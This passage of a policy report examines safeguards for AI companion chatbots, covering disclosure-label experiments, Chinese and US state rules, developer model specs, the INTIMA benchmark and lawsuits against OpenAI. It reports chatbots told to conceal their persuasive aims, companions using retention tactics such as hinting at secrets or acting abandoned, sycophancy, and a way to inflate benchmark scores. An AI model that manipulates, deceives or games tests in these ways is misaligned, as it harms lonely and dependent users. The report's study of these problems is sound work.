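These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If users already know that the agent isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. Both arguments could still be right if a reminder draws users' attention to something they know but aren't thinking about. But such a reminder might also weaken attachment, as Bores expects.

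The worry about distress is more persuasive. Some users take comfort from a companion and are also sad that it isn't a person. A reminder of this in the middle of a painful conversation could distress someone who has nobody else. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think the risk depends on the topic of conversation, so the same reminder might do no harm during a chat about films. They also warn that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thinking in extreme cases, but the evidence is very thin because it rests largely on one young person's last message.

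The wording of these disclosures matters too. *How to signal chatbots aren't human* (Higley, 2026), an interview with Campos-Castillo, gives the impression that New York's law requires a statement that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but Section 1702 of the law requires only a statement that the user isn't talking to a human. A lonely person may find "this is an AI" much easier to read than "this companion feels nothing for you", and some of the objection applies mainly to the second message.

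### What happens when people see an AI label?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a label in late July 2026, a week before Article 50 applied. They had 1,500 UK adults exchange two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. One group saw no label. A second saw a card reading "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions added, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide that it was trying to persuade.

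The label made no detectable difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it, and the experiment was large enough to rule out a true effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Any effect on people's warmth towards the chatbot was also small, at less than 5.2 points out of 100.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. But they didn't need it, because 98–99% of people in every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label thought they had seen one.

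This is the best experimental evidence on the objection, and it supports the claim that a notice has little effect on people who already know. It can't show whether reminders upset lonely users, because the participants had no bond with the chatbot, talked to it only once, about public policy, and didn't report whether they felt lonelier afterwards.

A label does matter when people would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, participants' closeness scores rose by 1.33 points after a deep conversation with an AI labelled as human, compared with 1.07 after one with a real person. The AI's advantage depended on that false label. California's rule for adults, which applies when someone would be misled, therefore has better support than a reminder every three hours to people who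 already know they are talking to an AI.

A company could test the objection properly and fairly easily. It could randomly assign regular users of a companion app to a daily notice, reminders during long conversations, or reminders that also suggest contacting a friend, then measure loneliness and time with other people for several months. For safety, it could withhold reminders during a crisis. Researchers could also run a rougher test using New York's law, by comparing users there with users in states without such a law, before and after it took effect. That would work only if companies had limited the reminders to New York.

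### Disclosing what the agent is trying to do

In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the third group saw the chatbot's instructions and moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much as the others. They argued back more in their minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The chatbot was identical for everyone and had no information about which card a person had seen, so the disclosure must have caused the difference.

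This partly answers a question left by the study of Day, the companion whose hidden strategies participants learned only at the end. Knowing a strategy from the start can help people resist it. But the card revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to conceal them together, and the instruction to conceal might explain much of the effect. Most people would become suspicious on learning that a chatbot had been told to hide something.

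A companion app could make a similar disclosure, such as "This character has instructions to keep the conversation going." This might help people leave when the character hints at a secret. But people wanted to go on chatting with Jessie partly out of curiosity, and knowing that a hint is meant to keep them talking doesn't remove the wish to hear the secret. The effect may also fade once people have seen the same disclosure many times, a problem that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge.

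Companies have little reason to disclose a chatbot's instructions voluntarily, because participants who saw the instructions rated the chatbot about 5 points colder and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Disclosure also helps only if it is accurate, so regulators would need a way to compare the disclosed instructions with those the chatbot actually receives.

### Limits on romance, dependence and engagement tactics

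A reminder does not change the agent's behaviour. Other rules restrict it directly, and China's restrict it most. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* explains that providers may not produce content that caters "excessively" to users in ways that create emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. They also may not use emotional manipulation to push people into decisions against their own interests. These limits protect adults as well as children.

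China's rules give minors extra protection. Providers can't offer them virtual partners or relatives, and need a parent's consent to offer other human-like services to a child under 14. Apps must have a mode for minors with time limits and alerts to guardians. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes protections for elderly users.

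Under China's rules for human-like AI services, an app must show a pop-up reminding users that the content comes from AI when they show signs of overdependence, according to *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. The reminder therefore goes to the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think it might hurt. It might also reach them at a better moment than a timed reminder would. Liu Xiaochun, a Beijing law scholar quoted by Xinhua, wants the reminder to include encouragement to see friends and family, which seems kinder than the reminder alone.

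American states have focused mostly on suicide, sexual content and children. California's law requires operators to take reasonable measures to keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit images for known minors, but it has no rule against encouraging dependence. An earlier draft addressed dependence by requiring operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging people to use them more. Trade associations for technology companies opposed the bill, and the final text includes neither requirement.

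From 1 January 2027, laws in Oregon and Washington go further by restricting specific manipulative tactics aimed at minors, such as reward loops and messages in which the agent acts abandoned, according to Just Security. The experiments on goodbyes by De Freitas and colleagues support restricting such tactics but also suggest a gap. Hinting at a secret kept people longest, and a rule against acting abandoned might not cover it. The participants were all adults, whom the new limits on these tactics don't protect.

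Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Keeping someone in a chat for an extra minute is unlikely to count as significant harm, and it would be hard to prove that months of affectionate messages had caused a particular harm. The UK has no equivalent of China's rules on dependence. Ofcom, its communications regulator, said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users create and share with others, but that law deals mainly with illegal content and content harmful to children.

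In November 2025, Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. This is simpler than deciding which affectionate messages go too far, but it also removes any comfort or conversation practice teenagers got from the app, and a determined 16-year-old can claim to be 18 or switch to another app.

The case for limiting emotional claims is stronger than for most of these measures because it rests on the randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues. Based on their results, a rule making agents more reserved would probably reduce adults' attachment, but might not make anyone healthier.

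### What happened in China

China's rules had visible effects before they came into force. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its user-made characters on 30 June. Doubao and Qwen, which had about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March, announced in early July that they would do the same around the 15th. Just Security describes people on the social network Rednote mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover. Some parents of young children were relieved.

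The companies had given ten days' notice, slightly less than OpenAI gave before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A safeguard against dependence therefore caused the kind of sudden loss that hurts dependent people most. The rules did not clearly require companies to remove every custom character. They exclude question-answering and work assistants that don't involve "sustained emotional interaction", but leave companies to judge where that begins. Removing all the characters was the safest choice for a company that also wanted to keep its general assistant.

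The users haven't necessarily stopped talking to companions. ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, another of its apps, which is built around characters. In Maoxiang's mode for minors, a child can choose from only four characters: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a tutor in classical Chinese. But under the app's July privacy policy, a child or guardian has to turn the mode on, and the app "may" require age checks. Children can also register with an adult's identity or phone number. Smaller apps kept their characters running after the deadline.

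Providers must assess the safety of their services at launch, and again when they pass a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service, how it responds to crises and how it protects minors and the elderly. It has no separate category for emotional dependence, even though preventing dependence is a main purpose of the rules. A company might reduce average use by closing the app to light users while its most dependent users used it as much as before.

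The rules give users a right to copy or delete their chat histories, Xinhua reports. This could make leaving an agent easier, because users can keep at least a record of the relationship.

Both China and California regulate a type of product, which makes it hard to decide how to treat general assistants. Neugnot-Cerioli argues for focusing on how a model behaves, because a general chatbot can become a companion in private. The UK survey by Kirk and colleagues supports this, since people who sought emotional support from AI mostly used general assistants. California's definition works better for these assistants than China's. It covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It would probably cover ChatGPT.

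### Developers' own rules

Companies also publish rules for their models. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and users' instructions are usually the clearest sign of what they intend.

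A lonely user may sincerely instruct a companion agent to say that it loves them and to beg them to stay. Following the instruction would be faithful in one sense, but respect for human agency and care for the user might be reasons to refuse. OpenAI sensibly argues that capable models need judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, but this makes compliance harder to check than a rule such as "never claim to be lonely" would.

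The rules for teenagers are more specific. The under-18 principles that OpenAI added in December 2025 put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and direct models to encourage offline relationships. Just Security reports that ChatGPT may place users it identifies as probably under 18 in a version with less romantic role-play, and that the company may notify parents with linked accounts if a teenager shows signs of acute distress. These measures depend on estimating age correctly.

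Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it "on reflection". For example, someone who just wants working code may be happy never to learn programming, but someone who wants to become a programmer may not. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude is meant to provide it and also help them find other sources of support.

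Whether people would endorse their use of an agent on reflection is a better standard than time spent, since some people use an agent a lot and are right to. But the agent can rarely infer this, and a person who is attached to the agent may not be able to tell either.

Publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it, as Anthropic found when it identified sycophancy in Claude's relationship guidance. Training a model to follow a rule can work. OpenAI's retraining sharply reduced undesired replies on emotional reliance in the company's own tests, but no one followed the users to see whether they became less reliant.

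### Scoring companion behaviour

Outsiders can check models with benchmarks. The INTIMA benchmark has 368 messages of the kind that attached users send, covering 31 behaviours such as giving the chatbot a name or describing it as a friend. An automated judge decides whether each reply reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. A reply might maintain a boundary by stating that the agent is software or suggesting that the user talk to someone else.

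Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite tested Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 with INTIMA, a benchmark for companionship behavior. All four models reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries, although they differed considerably in which boundaries they set. These results describe an older generation of models, from 2025 or earlier.

A more basic weakness is that INTIMA's scoring counts a reminder that the model isn't human as a boundary, so a model could improve its score by adding "as an AI" to affectionate replies. The label experiment suggests that this may change nothing for users who already know they are talking to an AI. INTIMA also tests replies to single messages, but an agent may hold a boundary in the first conversation and drop it weeks later. The benchmark is useful for comparing models, but nobody has shown that people who use a higher-scoring model become less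 dependent on it.

Testing the model alone also misses what the app adds. An app built on a restrained model can still open with a romantic character and charge for more intimacy. *Playing Games with My Heart* therefore evaluated five companion apps by going through each as a customer would, from sign-up to the features available before and after subscribing, and by reading their terms and privacy policies.

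### Enforcement and the suits against OpenAI

Rules change behaviour more reliably when breaking them is expensive. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but users can't sue under that law. A full year of violations would cost at most about $5.5 million, which a large company could afford. California lets injured users sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots in September 2025, but almost a year later it had taken no enforcement action, Just Security reports.

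States have also sued under other laws. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies.

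No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Even if the states win, individual cases can't show how often a design causes harm. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, and those might include experiments on tone, retention and dependence that outside researchers can't run.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

The table sorts the main safeguards by who or what researchers have tested them on. Some of the evidence comes from earlier sections.

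| Safeguard | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Label saying that the agent is AI | Users | No measurable effect on persuasion or warmth in one short political chat |
| Disclosure of the agent's purpose and instructions | Users | About half as much persuasion |
| Neutral reply to a goodbye | Users | People left sooner than after manipulative replies |
| Less friendship-seeking manner | Users | Less attachment, no clear change in mental health |
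| Statement that the agent has no feelings | Users, as readers only | Adolescents felt less close to the chatbot |
| Training on crises and emotional reliance | Models only | Fewer undesired replies |
| Instructions to be both warm and accurate | Models only | Less sycophancy than with instructions to be a warm friend |
| Tone adapted to the task | Models only | More honest under pressure than uniform warmth, with some uncertainty |
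| Repeated reminders to companion users | Untested | – |
| Break prompts and pop-ups at signs of dependence | Untested | – |
| Bans on virtual partners or open-ended chat for minors | Untested | – |

Governments already require several of the untested safeguards. California's operators will start sending annual reports to the state in July 2027, but these will cover how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow, not whether those users contacted the services.
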